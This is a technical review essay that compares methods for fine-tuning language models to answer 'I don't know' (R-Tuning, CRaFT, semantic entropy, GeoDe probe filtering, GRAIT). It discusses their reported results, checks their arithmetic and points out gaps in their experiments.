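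| Selection of training questions | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | MMLU THS | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 63.9 | 21.6 | 20.4 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 18.8 |
| Accuracy and certainty | 57.5 | 15.3 | 27.2 | 49.1 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| Accuracy and rehearsal | 62.1 | 18.4 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| All three (CRaFT) | 53.3 | 9.6 | 34.0 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 |

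On MMLU, compared with training on plain labels, CRaFT cut wrong answers by 12.0 points, which was more than half of them, but it also cut right answers by 10.6 points and raised refusals from 14.5% to 37.1%. The rise in refusals is odd for a method meant to reduce excess abstention. The additional refusals were selective, though. If the model trained on plain labels had refused another 22.6% of the questions at random, it would have lost about 17 points of right answers and 6 points of wrong ones.

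Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Under Terven and colleagues' scoring rule, CRaFT beats plain labels on MMLU only if the threshold $\tau$ is above 0.47. At 0.5, where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, CRaFT gains 0.007 points per question. At 0.85 it gains 0.086, because wrong answers lose many more points. The gain looks large under THS partly because, for this model on MMLU, each wrong answer cancels two right ones.

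The size of the rehearsal set also affects the result. Zhu and colleagues tried 200, 500, 1,000 and 1,629 questions on MMLU, and THS was 27.7, 28.4, 34.0 and 31.2 respectively. All four scores beat plain labels, but the main reported figure is the highest of the four, and the smallest set scored only half a point above certainty selection alone. Size made little difference in a similar test of Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA, where scores ranged from 23.2 to 23.9.

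The gains were smaller in settings other than Llama 3 on MMLU. Llama-2-7b-chat's score rose from 11.3 to 12.5 on MMLU and from 19.7 to 23.3 on TriviaQA. Zhu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on TriviaQA and tested it on Natural Questions, where its score rose from −0.1 to 0.4, still barely better than random refusal.

The most informative failure is the TriviaQA result for certainty alone. Zhu and colleagues write that adding certainty brought significant gains on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but it lowered Llama 3's THS on TriviaQA from 18.8 to 12.8. The model answered 8.5% more of the questions, and more than half of the additional answers were wrong. Certainty selection may have removed from the unknown set the questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly, leaving the model with no examples of refusing them. However, the same selection slightly helped Llama-2-7b-chat,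 so this explanation needs a direct test on confidently wrong answers.

*DeclineCraft* (2026), a retrieval benchmark published in October, gives another reason to check what was gained in return for the lost right answers. It tests models that answer using retrieved documents, including some fine-tuned to abstain. One of these, Trust-Align 3B, correctly refused 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before the fine-tuning. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, while every configuration outside the Trust-Align pair attempted at least 78.7%. On the answerable questions it refused, the other configurations averaged 65.7% accuracy, close to their 68.5% on all answerable questions. The refused questions were therefore hardly more difficult for other models than answerable questions overall, although Trust-Align's own starting model got only 43.2% of them right. *DeclineCraft*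 concludes that the fine-tuning moved models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving it.

CRaFT's positive THS shows that its refusals were better than random, but not that filtering beat plain labels at the same level of caution. A fairer test would raise the share of "I don't know" targets in the unfiltered set until a model trained on it also answered 63% of the MMLU questions, then compare the two models' error rates.

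### What the rehearsal step detects

During rehearsal, the model improved on 69% of low-accuracy questions in MMLU and 12% in TriviaQA. The two measurements work differently, so we can infer little from this gap about how much the model learned.

On MMLU, a model can raise the probability of the correct letter on many questions just by becoming less confident. Spreading its probability more evenly over the four letters raises the correct letter's probability where it started low and lowers it where it started high. Consistent with this, accuracy rose on only about 13% of the questions where it had started at 0.5 or above. Some of the improvement is probably real, since ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU raised the share of right answers by 2.7 points.

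On TriviaQA, each accuracy comes from ten samples, so it varies by chance. If a question with $p = 0.3$ got fewer than five right answers in the first ten samples, an unchanged model would get more right in a second ten 47% of the time. If a quarter of the low-accuracy questions were like this and the model never got the others right, chance alone would produce the whole 12%.

Results from rehearsal sets of different sizes give some support to this explanation. With 200, 1,000 and 3,000 questions, the number of low-accuracy questions that improved stayed between 5,034 and 5,102. If the model were learning, fifteen times as much training data should have had some effect. With 8,000 questions, the number rose to 9,553, or 23% of the total. Zhu and colleagues count the questions whose accuracy rose but not those whose accuracy fell. If falls were about as common as rises among questions with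 a few right answers, that would suggest the changes were due to chance.

The rehearsal for Llama 3 on TriviaQA also used a maximum learning rate one-eighth that of the main run it was meant to imitate, and 1,000 questions instead of 10,000. It may therefore miss much of the change that happens during the main run.

This step can improve the labels even if the model has not changed. Measuring again amounts to drawing ten more answers, and a question whose count rises from four to six is probably borderline, so removing it can help. A researcher could separate this effect from that of changing knowledge by sampling the original model twice and discarding the questions whose accuracy rose. If this filter, which takes less compute, worked equally well, the rehearsal would be unnecessary.

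### Splitting by certainty alone

CRaFT still uses reference answers to measure accuracy. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, sort the questions without them. They sample ten answers at temperature 1.0 and group those that mean the same thing, which another language model decides by checking whether each answer implies the other. If the groups have sizes $|C_1|, \dots, |C_m|$, the semantic entropy is

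$$SE = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|C_i|}{10}\ln\frac{|C_i|}{10}.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings have a semantic entropy of 2.30. The entropy version of R-Tuning compares the answers as strings, so it would treat "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as a disagreement. Questions with a semantic entropy above a threshold get "I don't know" as their target, and the others get the model's own answer, sampled at temperature 0.1.

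The threshold controls how much the model's answers can disagree before the target becomes "I don't know". Tjandra and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 2.25. If nine of ten answers agree in meaning and one differs, the entropy is 0.33, which is enough to change the target at the lowest threshold. At the highest threshold, the target changes only if all ten answers differ in meaning.

This method avoids errors in the reference answers, but it handles consistent mistakes worse than any of the other methods. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, this method trains the model to give that answer. The all-or-nothing filter would have trained the model to refuse the question, and CRaFT would probably have left the question out.

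Tjandra and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 2,000 training questions from each dataset. Their score measures the distance from a model that answers everything correctly, so lower is better. For short answers to questions like those in training, semantic entropy scored 0.428, string entropy 0.438, R-Tuning 0.469 and the original model 0.467. For sentence-length answers to such questions, semantic entropy scored 0.364, string entropy 0.521, R-Tuning 0.399 and the original model 0.380.

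Grouping by meaning helps with full sentences, which a model can word in many ways. With short answers, it made little difference, and no method was consistently ahead across thresholds. Both entropy methods had an advantage over R-Tuning because the researchers used held-out questions to choose the best of nine thresholds for them, while R-Tuning had no threshold to choose.

### A case for keeping inconsistent questions

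An experiment on ordinary fine-tuning suggests that some questions with inconsistent answers are valuable, although filters remove them on the assumption that they do more harm than good. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions into four groups according to how well Google's PaLM 2-S model answered them. They gave the model ten prompts per question, each with a different set of four worked examples, and for each prompt collected one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5.

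A question was HighlyKnown (24% of questions) if all ten greedy answers were right and MaybeKnown (23%) if only some were. It was WeaklyKnown (17%) if no greedy answer was right but at least one sampled answer was, and Unknown (36%) if all 170 answers were wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of questions from each group, always with the correct answer as the target. The table shows test accuracy when training stopped at the best point on held-out data, and after 50 passes through the training data.

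| Training questions | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions | All, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 25.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 41.8 |

Training on MaybeKnown questions gave the best overall result. Most of the gain came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 9.8 points higher than after training on HighlyKnown questions. Performance on HighlyKnown test questions was almost unchanged. The all-or-nothing filter and CRaFT both choose their known examples from the most consistent questions, so they could produce a model that is worse at answering borderline questions it might have got right.

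The finding does not show that every inconsistent question is worth keeping. WeaklyKnown questions are inconsistent too, and training on them gave a lower overall score than training on HighlyKnown ones. MaybeKnown questions also differ from borderline ones as defined here. Gekhman and colleagues identified them by changing the examples in the prompt while using greedy decoding, so the model may give a stable answer to a MaybeKnown question under each prompt, and its accuracy on that question may be far from a threshold of 0.5.

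Every question in these runs also had its correct answer as the training target, whereas abstention fine-tuning gives many inconsistent questions the target "I don't know". The result therefore supports labelling inconsistent questions as known, but gives no reason to train a model to refuse them. It also comes from one model and one type of question, built from database facts such as where a place is or who founded a company. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds that earlier studies mostly mixed different types of knowledge in training, so the overall figures may hide differences between those types.

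The same paper suggests that filtering helps more when training lasts longer. In separate runs, Gekhman and colleagues removed all Unknown questions from mixed training sets. With early stopping, after about five to ten passes, this made almost no difference, because the model had not yet learned most of the answers to the Unknown questions. After 50 passes, the filtered sets gave clearly better results. A filter tested only after long training could look more useful than it would be in a shorter run.

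One of their experiments comes close to abstention fine-tuning. They took a training set that was half known and half Unknown and changed the targets of the Unknown half to "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the correct answers for both halves answered every question and got 43.0% right. Abstention training therefore reduced right answers from 43.0% to 36.3% of all questions and wrong answers from 57.0% to 22.4%. After 50 passes over the training data, the abstaining model still got 61.8% of the questions it answered right, while the other model's accuracy had dropped to 38.8%.

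In this training set, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown questions counted as known, since a single right answer in 170 was enough to avoid the "Unknown" label. This labelling method is about as far from the all-or-nothing rule as possible, yet the model trained with it still abstained usefully. Gekhman and colleagues did not compare that model with one trained without the inconsistent questions.

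## Filtering by the model's internal state

Sampling ten answers to every training question is slow and uses only the model's written output. *Purging the Gray Zone* proposes *GeoDe* (Geometric Denoising), which instead filters questions by the model's hidden state and needs graded answers to only 10,000 of them.

### From a hidden state to a distance

GeoDe's probe, a logistic regression with weights $w$ and an offset $b$, converts a hidden state $x$ into a predicted probability that the model will answer correctly:

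$$P(\text{known} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}.$$

The signed distance from a hidden state to the probe's boundary, where this probability is 50%, is

$$s(x) = \frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It is positive on the known side and negative on the unknown side.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, so $\lVert w \rVert = 5$. The state $(3, 4)$ has a distance of $(9 + 16 - 5)/5 = 4$ and a predicted probability above 99.9%. The state $(1, 1)$ has a distance of 0.4 and a probability of 88%, and the state $(0, 0)$ has a distance of $-1$ and a probability of 0.7%.

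For a given probe, the predicted probability depends only on a question's distance from the boundary, so the farthest questions are those whose probability is farthest from 50%. Distance adds no information beyond the probe's confidence.

*Purging the Gray Zone* prints the distance formula with an absolute value in the numerator, but labels questions by whether the distance is above or below zero. An absolute value is never negative, so the printed formula would never give the label "unknown". The researchers must have used the signed version for labelling.

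The procedure has six steps.

1. Have the model answer 10,000 questions from the TriviaQA training set, and grade the answers.
2. Record the hidden state for each question and train the probe to predict the grades.
3. Compute the signed distance for each of the other 77,622 questions.
4. Keep the 25% with the largest distance in either direction, about 19,400 questions.
5. Label the kept questions by the sign of the distance. Those on the known side keep their reference answer as the target, and those on the unknown side get "I don't know".
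6. Fine-tune the model on the result for three passes.

The all-or-nothing filter would need about 876,000 sampled answers to cover the same training set.

### The gray zone and where to read the state

GeoDe's plots of hidden states show that known and unknown questions overlap around the probe's boundary. GeoDe removes the questions in this overlap, called the "gray zone", before training because it treats their accuracy labels as unreliable.

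They tried reading the hidden state at two tokens, both in the model's last layer, and neither worked consistently better. One is the last token of the question. The other is the last token of the model's own answer, which the model generates by greedy decoding and then processes together with the question. Using the question state takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to answer the 77,622 questions. The answer state also reflects which answer the model gave.

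As evidence for the gray zone, the researchers sorted questions into tenths by distance and measured how well the probe separated right answers from wrong ones in each tenth. The AUROC was below 0.6 (chance is 0.5) in the nearest tenth and rose with distance.

A perfectly calibrated probe would show much the same pattern. If it gave the tenth of questions nearest the boundary probabilities spread evenly between 40% and 60%, its AUROC on those questions would be 0.57. The low AUROC near the boundary is therefore weak evidence that the accuracy labels there are wrong.

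### Two changes at once

GeoDe discards questions near the boundary and replaces the accuracy labels with the probe's predictions. Either change can be made without the other, and the experiments cover three of the four combinations. The $F1_{rel}$ scores here are for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, with the probe applied to the question state.

| | No distance filter | Farthest 25% only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy labels | 75.0 (R-Tuning) | not reported |
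| Probe labels | 73.3 (Probe-Tuning) | 77.6 (GeoDe) |

The missing combination would show whether filtering by distance solves the problem of noisy accuracy labels. It would have been easy to run, since it needs only one graded answer for each of the 19,400 kept questions.

Relabelling with a probe could help by averaging out chance errors in the labels. Suppose 100 questions have nearly the same hidden state, and the model gets each right 90% of the time. If each label comes from a single answer, about ten questions will be labelled unknown by chance. A probe trained on many such questions predicts about 90% for all of them and labels them all known.

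But suppose instead that the model always gets 90 of the questions right and always gets the other ten wrong. The accuracy labels are now correct, but the probe's predictions would be the same as before, so it replaces ten correct labels with wrong ones.

Relabelling also changes the explanation for why filtering works. The researchers attribute poor results near the boundary to contradictory gradients from questions that look alike but have opposite targets. With accuracy labels, two questions can have almost identical hidden states and opposite targets, wherever they lie relative to the boundary. With probe labels, a flat surface separates all known questions from all unknown ones, so the targets never contradict each other in that sense. Filtering more plausibly helps GeoDe because many labels close to the surface will still not match the correctness of the model's actual answers, and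 because small differences in hidden state may be hard to learn.

### Where Probe-Tuning comes from

Probe-Tuning simplifies a method for long texts from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had models write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, then split the texts into single claims. A probe on the model's hidden states predicted whether each claim was true. The researchers deleted the claims it predicted were false, merged the rest into a new training text, and used a refusal only when no claims were left.

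For comparison, the researchers also filtered the claims with an external checker that looked for support in a reference document, mostly from Wikipedia. They equalised the number of claims in the training texts because shorter texts tend to contain fewer errors. After training on its own filtered biographies, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote new ones in which 76.6% of claims were correct with the probe and 69.5% with the external checker, compared with 29.6% before training. Keeping claims at random gave 53.4%, so about half of the probe's improvement did not come from selecting true claims.

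Although the claims the probe kept were less accurate than those the external checker kept, training on them usually produced a more accurate model. Claims that only the probe accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed, so Newman and colleagues may have taught the model to make safer statements. The advantage was also uneven. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on plot summaries, the two filters scored 59.2% and 59.1%.

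*Purging the Gray Zone* tests a version in which the probe gives one verdict per question. This makes its mistakes more serious, because wrongly rejecting a trivia question turns its entire target into a refusal, while wrongly rejecting a claim in a biography removes only one sentence.

### What relabelling and filtering each contributed

The table gives $F1_{rel}$ for the main experiments, averaged over three random seeds. The models were trained only on TriviaQA, so the other three datasets test whether the training generalizes.

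| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama3-8B-Instruct** | | | | |
| R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Probe-Tuning, question state | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| GeoDe, question state | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Probe-Tuning, answer state | 73.4 | 56.9 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
| GeoDe, answer state | 76.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 | 31.2 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | |
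| R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Probe-Tuning, question state | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| GeoDe, question state | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| Probe-Tuning, answer state | 74.1 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| GeoDe, answer state | 75.6 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 22.8 |

Relabelling alone did not help consistently. Across the sixteen comparisons, Probe-Tuning beat R-Tuning seven times, lost eight times and tied once. Adding the distance filter to the probe labels raised the score in all sixteen, by 2.7 points on average, so the filter seems to be the useful part of GeoDe. However, the sixteen results come from only four training configurations, each tested on four sets, so they are not fully independent. The paper also does not report how much the scores varied between seeds.

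An independent study, *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026), also found that swapping the labels makes little difference. It labelled questions without reference answers, using the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. The training target was "I'm not sure" if that average fell below a cut-off, and the model's own answer otherwise. The study compared this method with correctness labels on six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, choosing the cut-off so that both versions answered about the same share of questions. The error rates among answered questions never differed by more than four percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlapped for every model.

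The result from Asaria and colleagues supports the claim that correctness labels have no large, general advantage over labels from a model's own confidence, but it does not show that the two kinds of label are equally good. With Qwen3-1.7B, the model trained on its own confidence answered only 8% of the 700 test questions, or about 56, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference. Asaria and colleagues also did not use a hidden-state probe.

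Most of GeoDe's gains over R-Tuning on Qwen3-8B are small. On Natural Questions, telling Qwen3-8B to say "I don't know" when unsure, without any training, scored 59.8, which beat R-Tuning and was 0.2 points below GeoDe with the answer state.

### Near and far questions compared

To test whether distance matters, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately on the farthest quarter of the questions, the middle quarter (the 37.5th to 62.5th percentiles of distance) and the nearest quarter.

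| Training questions | Question state: TriviaQA | Question state: Natural Questions | Answer state: TriviaQA | Answer state: Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 | 74.1 | 58.1 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 | 70.5 | 56.6 |

This is the best evidence for the filter because the three sets are equal in size, so the number of training steps can't explain the differences.

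The mix of labels alone can change how often a model answers, as the paper's experiment on the share of known examples shows. The paper does not give the share of known questions in each quarter, and its descriptions of the selection leave the mix unclear. The written algorithm applies one cut-off to both sides of the boundary, so whichever side has more extreme distances supplies more of the training set. The diagram shows the farthest questions picked on each side, which could produce a different mix.

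The separate scores for answering and abstaining give a partial check. With the question state on TriviaQA, the farthest quarter scored higher than the nearest by 2.5 points on $F1_{ans}$ and 6.2 points on $F1_{abs}$. A change in mix usually makes a model answer more or abstain more, which tends to raise one score and lower the other. Both can rise if the nearest quarter had pushed the model far from a good balance, so the check doesn't settle the matter, though publishing three percentages would.

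All six published answer-state scores for the middle quarter ($F1_{ans}$, $F1_{abs}$ and $F1_{rel}$ on two datasets) are identical to those for Probe-Tuning with the answer state. Two different training sets would hardly ever produce six matching scores, so one row is probably a copy of the other. If the middle-quarter row is the wrong one, only the farthest and nearest quarters are left as answer-state evidence that results improve steadily with distance.

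Training on only the nearest quarter, chosen with the question state, scored 73.2 on TriviaQA, surprisingly close to Probe-Tuning's 73.3 without a filter. Flipping a coin for each question would score about 50 at this model's initial accuracy. If the gray zone were mostly noise, training on it alone should have lowered the score much more. This may be because probe labels guarantee separation, so even questions close to a boundary show where it lies.

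### How much to keep

The researchers also varied the share of questions that GeoDe keeps, again using Qwen3-8B and the question state. Multiplying each share by the 77,622 available questions gives the question counts.

| Share kept | Questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 4,900 | 68.1 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 19.1 |
| 12.5% | 9,700 | 73.4 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 20.4 |
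| 25% | 19,400 | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 38,800 | 75.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 20.9 |
| 75% | 58,200 | 75.4 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 20.6 |

The smallest set should have the most reliable labels, but it gave the worst model. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of data. At their batch size of 16, three passes over 4,900 questions come to about 900 weight updates, compared with 3,600 for the 25% set. But the smallest set also contains only the most extreme questions, which may leave a model unprepared for ordinary ones. Gekhman and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model only on facts it already recalled perfectly. Training on 4,900 questions drawn at random from the farthest 25% would distinguish between the two explanations.

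The other end of the table doesn't fit the noise explanation well. Going from 50% to 75% adds questions much closer to the boundary than going from 25% to 50%, so it should do more harm if noise is the cause. On TriviaQA, it lowered the score by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.0 for the earlier step.

The size of the reported gain depends on the choice of 25%. At 50%, GeoDe would have beaten R-Tuning on TriviaQA by 0.6 points and lost to the all-or-nothing filter. The researchers say they chose settings by grid search, but they don't say on which data. If they used these test sets, the 77.6 is somewhat inflated.

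### Against the all-or-nothing filter

The all-or-nothing filter keeps accuracy labels and uses no probe, so it is the closest thing in the paper to the missing combination. On TriviaQA it scored 76.2, which is 1.2 points above R-Tuning and 0.6 points above GeoDe with the answer state. GeoDe with the question state gained 2.6 points over R-Tuning. On Natural Questions the filter scored 60.0, the same as GeoDe with the answer state and 1.6 points below GeoDe with the question state.

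The researchers conclude that the consistency filter "remains inferior to our method", but on TriviaQA this is true of only one of the two versions of GeoDe. They ran the comparison on one model and two datasets, and they don't report how many questions passed the consistency filter or how many of those were known. GeoDe's clearest advantage over the consistency filter is that it needs less compute, so a laboratory that already has ten samples per question would have less reason to switch.

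### Where GeoDe did not win

GeoDe mostly did better in experiments with smaller models. On TriviaQA it beat R-Tuning by 2.3 points with Qwen3-4B and by 0.8 with Qwen3-1.7B. On Natural Questions, though, Qwen3-1.7B scored 53.8 with GeoDe and 54.1 with R-Tuning, contrary to the paper's claim of consistent gains on all four sets. That 0.3-point difference could easily be chance. The researchers have not tested models larger than 8 billion parameters.

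The other exception comes from tests in which the model reads a passage containing the answer before it replies. In these tests, a question counts as unknown if the initial model gets it wrong even with the passage. These are also the only GeoDe results that include the plain shares of right and wrong answers, so the Truthful Helpfulness Score can be calculated from them. Random abstention gets zero on this score.

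| Method | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | $F1_{rel}$ | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 71.2 | 28.8 | – | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0 | 11.8 | 63.7 | 31.8 |
| Probe-Tuning, question state | 67.3 | 13.0 | 61.0 | 35.2 |
| GeoDe, question state | 51.5 | 9.2 | 61.8 | 28.8 |
| Probe-Tuning, answer state | 54.8 | 11.9 | 63.2 | 25.4 |
| GeoDe, answer state | 55.8 | 9.2 | 69.3 | 33.1 |

With the question state, GeoDe scored below R-Tuning on both $F1_{rel}$ and THS. With the answer state, it had the highest $F1_{rel}$ but not the highest THS. Probe-Tuning with the question state had the highest THS, even though its $F1_{rel}$ was the lowest in the table. Probe-Tuning's right answers fell by only 3.9 points, while its wrong answers fell by more than half.

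Compared with Probe-Tuning, filtering by the question state reduced wrong answers by another 3.8 points but also reduced right answers by 15.8 points. Under the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues, this raises the score only if the threshold $\tau$ is above 0.81. When the researchers added related passages that lacked the answer, GeoDe beat R-Tuning in both versions, but Probe-Tuning with the question state again had the highest THS.

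One of their examples, a question about where the Latin language came from, shows how the probe can go wrong when passages are added. The probe's confidence was 0.605 on the question alone, fell to 0.456 after a passage that contained the right answer, and rose to 0.721 after a further passage that did not. The model then gave a wrong answer.

The evaluation also included questions that have no answer. Qwen3-8B refused 94.5% of questions about invented entities after question-state GeoDe training and 78.2% after R-Tuning. On questions with false premises, it refused 67.6% and 67.5%, respectively. High refusal rates on sets like these are hard to interpret because a model that refuses every question would also score 100%.

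### Wrong answers that look like knowledge

GeoDe assumes that a hidden state far on the known side means the model will answer correctly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is correct. For example, a model that strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago can use that link to answer correctly that he taught law there or wrongly that he was born there.

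They asked Llama-3-8B 12,293 questions about the father, mother, spouse or birth date of thousands of people. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, which meant the model had relied heavily on what it had learned about that person. They called the other errors "unassociated". These amount to guesses that would hardly change with a different name. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

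They then tested abstention fine-tuning directly. They trained one copy of the model on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 unassociated errors, with refusals as the targets for the errors. It then refused 82% of new unassociated errors. A second copy, trained the same way on associated errors, refused only 33% of new associated errors.

The first copy treated associated errors much like knowledge, refusing 28% of them and 29.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

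Probes had the same difficulty. Reading the last token's state, a probe separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but managed only 0.69 for associated errors, even when it had trained on nothing else. A stricter cut-off hardly helps. If a test set has equal numbers of correct answers and associated errors, 37% of the answers that this probe rates as more likely right than wrong are errors. Among those it rates at least 90% likely to be right, 34% are still errors. (Both figures follow from the detection rates that Cheang and colleagues report.)

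This matters because GeoDe's filter requires more confidence. An associated error far on the known side would pass the filter and be labelled "known". Its target would then be the reference answer, so the model would be trained to state a fact that it does not recall. Asaria and colleagues likewise name confidently wrong answers as the main failure of labels based on a model's own probabilities, and put them at 36% of all items. That figure must come from a much looser cut-off than their main comparison, where no model trained on its own confidence answered more than 38% of the questions and most of the answers were right.

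GeoDe beat R-Tuning on nearly all of its test questions, which presumably include associated errors, so the problem limits the gain without cancelling it. Associated errors were also only 16% of all wrong answers, but that share depends on the questions. For the most popular group of people in the study, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so a probe would tend to miss nearly three in ten errors. People presumably ask about famous subjects more often than obscure ones.

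A stronger reply is that even accurate labels don't solve the problem. The copy that refused only 33% of associated errors had trained on 1,000 correctly labeled examples of them. Measuring the model's certainty doesn't help much either, because the model tends to repeat these errors when it is sampled again. When Cheang and colleagues measured certainty by the agreement among five sampled answers, the AUROC was 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

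The evidence is also narrow, since all the questions concern four facts about people and the refusal training was a single pass over 2,000 examples. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so some signal exists, and a longer run or a more complex probe might find more. Nobody has yet counted associated errors in TriviaQA or in the questions that GeoDe keeps.

GeoDe could at least avoid training on the model's confident wrong answers as knowledge. A researcher could have the model answer the 19,400 kept questions, grade the answers against TriviaQA's reference answers, and drop every question where the probe and the grade disagree. The trained model would probably still give confident wrong answers, because dropping these questions does not teach it to refuse them. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking such answers against an outside source.

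## Reweighting examples or replacing the hard label

Filtering either keeps a question at full weight or drops it. Softer remedies use more of the information in the samples. Some keep the known and unknown labels but weight the examples differently. Others replace the label with a target based on how often the model was right. Reinforcement learning relies least on the labels because it can score each reply as the model produces it.

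### Choosing and weighting examples by gradient

GRAIT comes from the same group as CRaFT and labels questions in the usual way, with a threshold of 0.5. It then uses gradients to choose which unknown questions to train on and how heavily to weight them. The gradient of the loss on an example has one entry for each trainable weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. To a first approximation, a training step on question $x$ changes the loss on question $x'$ by

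$$\Delta L(x') \approx -\eta\; g(x)\cdot g(x'),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and training on one question lowers the loss on the other.

Let $g(x)$ be the gradient when the target for $x$ is "I don't know", $\bar g_U$ its average over the unknown questions and $\bar g_K$ its average over the known ones. Known questions keep their answers as targets during training, so $\bar g_K$ serves only to measure how strongly an example pushes them towards refusal. Zhu and colleagues define the refusal influence of an unknown question as

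$$I_{\text{ref}}(x) = g(x)\cdot \bar g_U$$

and train on the unknown questions that score highest. The stable influence subtracts the side effect on known questions:

$$I_{\text{sta}}(x) = g(x)\cdot(\bar g_U - \bar g_K).$$

It determines the weight of each of the $n$ selected questions,

$$\omega(x) = \frac{e^{I_{\text{sta}}(x)/h}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{I_{\text{sta}}(x_j)/h}},$$

which multiplies that question's loss. The setting $h$ is 0.05 in the main experiments, and lower values make the weights more unequal. Known examples all have a weight of 1. The paper's text has the weights for unknown questions adding up to 1, but the formula makes them average 1.

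This example uses gradients with two entries, though real ones have millions. Suppose $\bar g_U = (0.4, 0.3)$, $\bar g_K = (0.2, 0.4)$, and there is room for two of three unknown questions.

| Question | Gradient | Push on unknown questions ($I_{\text{ref}}$) | Push on known questions | $I_{\text{sta}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 1.66 |
| B | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
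| C | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | dropped |

Training on question B teaches refusal most effectively, so B easily passes the selection. But it pushes the model almost as strongly towards refusing known questions, so B gets a fifth of A's weight.

Questions like B are probably common. On MMLU, the push on unknown questions correlated at 0.886 with the push on known ones. Selecting by refusal influence therefore favours examples that also cause excess abstention, and the weights have to offset some of that excess.

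The derivation of the stable influence is shaky. It assumes that when a training step makes "I don't know" more likely on a known question, the loss on the correct answer rises by as much as the loss on the refusal falls. But the paper also assumes that the average gradients for answers and refusals are perpendicular, and reports a dot product of 0.008 between them for Llama-2-7b-chat. If they are perpendicular, a refusal step would on average leave the loss on the answers unchanged. The formula is still a reasonable rule of thumb, because an example that makes the model refuse everything is less useful than one that makes it refuse the right questions.

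Neither formula uses the sampled accuracy, so GRAIT deals with unreliable labels only indirectly. A question wrongly labelled unknown probably has a gradient like those of known questions, which would lower its weight, but a question wrongly labelled known keeps its full weight.

### What does the work in GRAIT

Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU with each part of the method removed. The table shows right and wrong answers as percentages of all questions. It also shows THS, a score on which random refusal gets zero.

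| Training | Right | Wrong | THS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels (R-Tuning) | 63.9 | 21.6 | 20.4 |
| Weights without selection | 64.1 | 21.4 | 20.9 |
| Selection without weights | 49.6 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| Both (GRAIT) | 50.4 | 6.9 | 36.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement appears to come from selecting the data. Adding the weights raised the score by 0.9 points with the selected data and 0.5 with the unselected data. Six values of $h$ between 0.01 and 1 gave scores from 35.5 to 36.6. Differences this small could be chance, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated runs.

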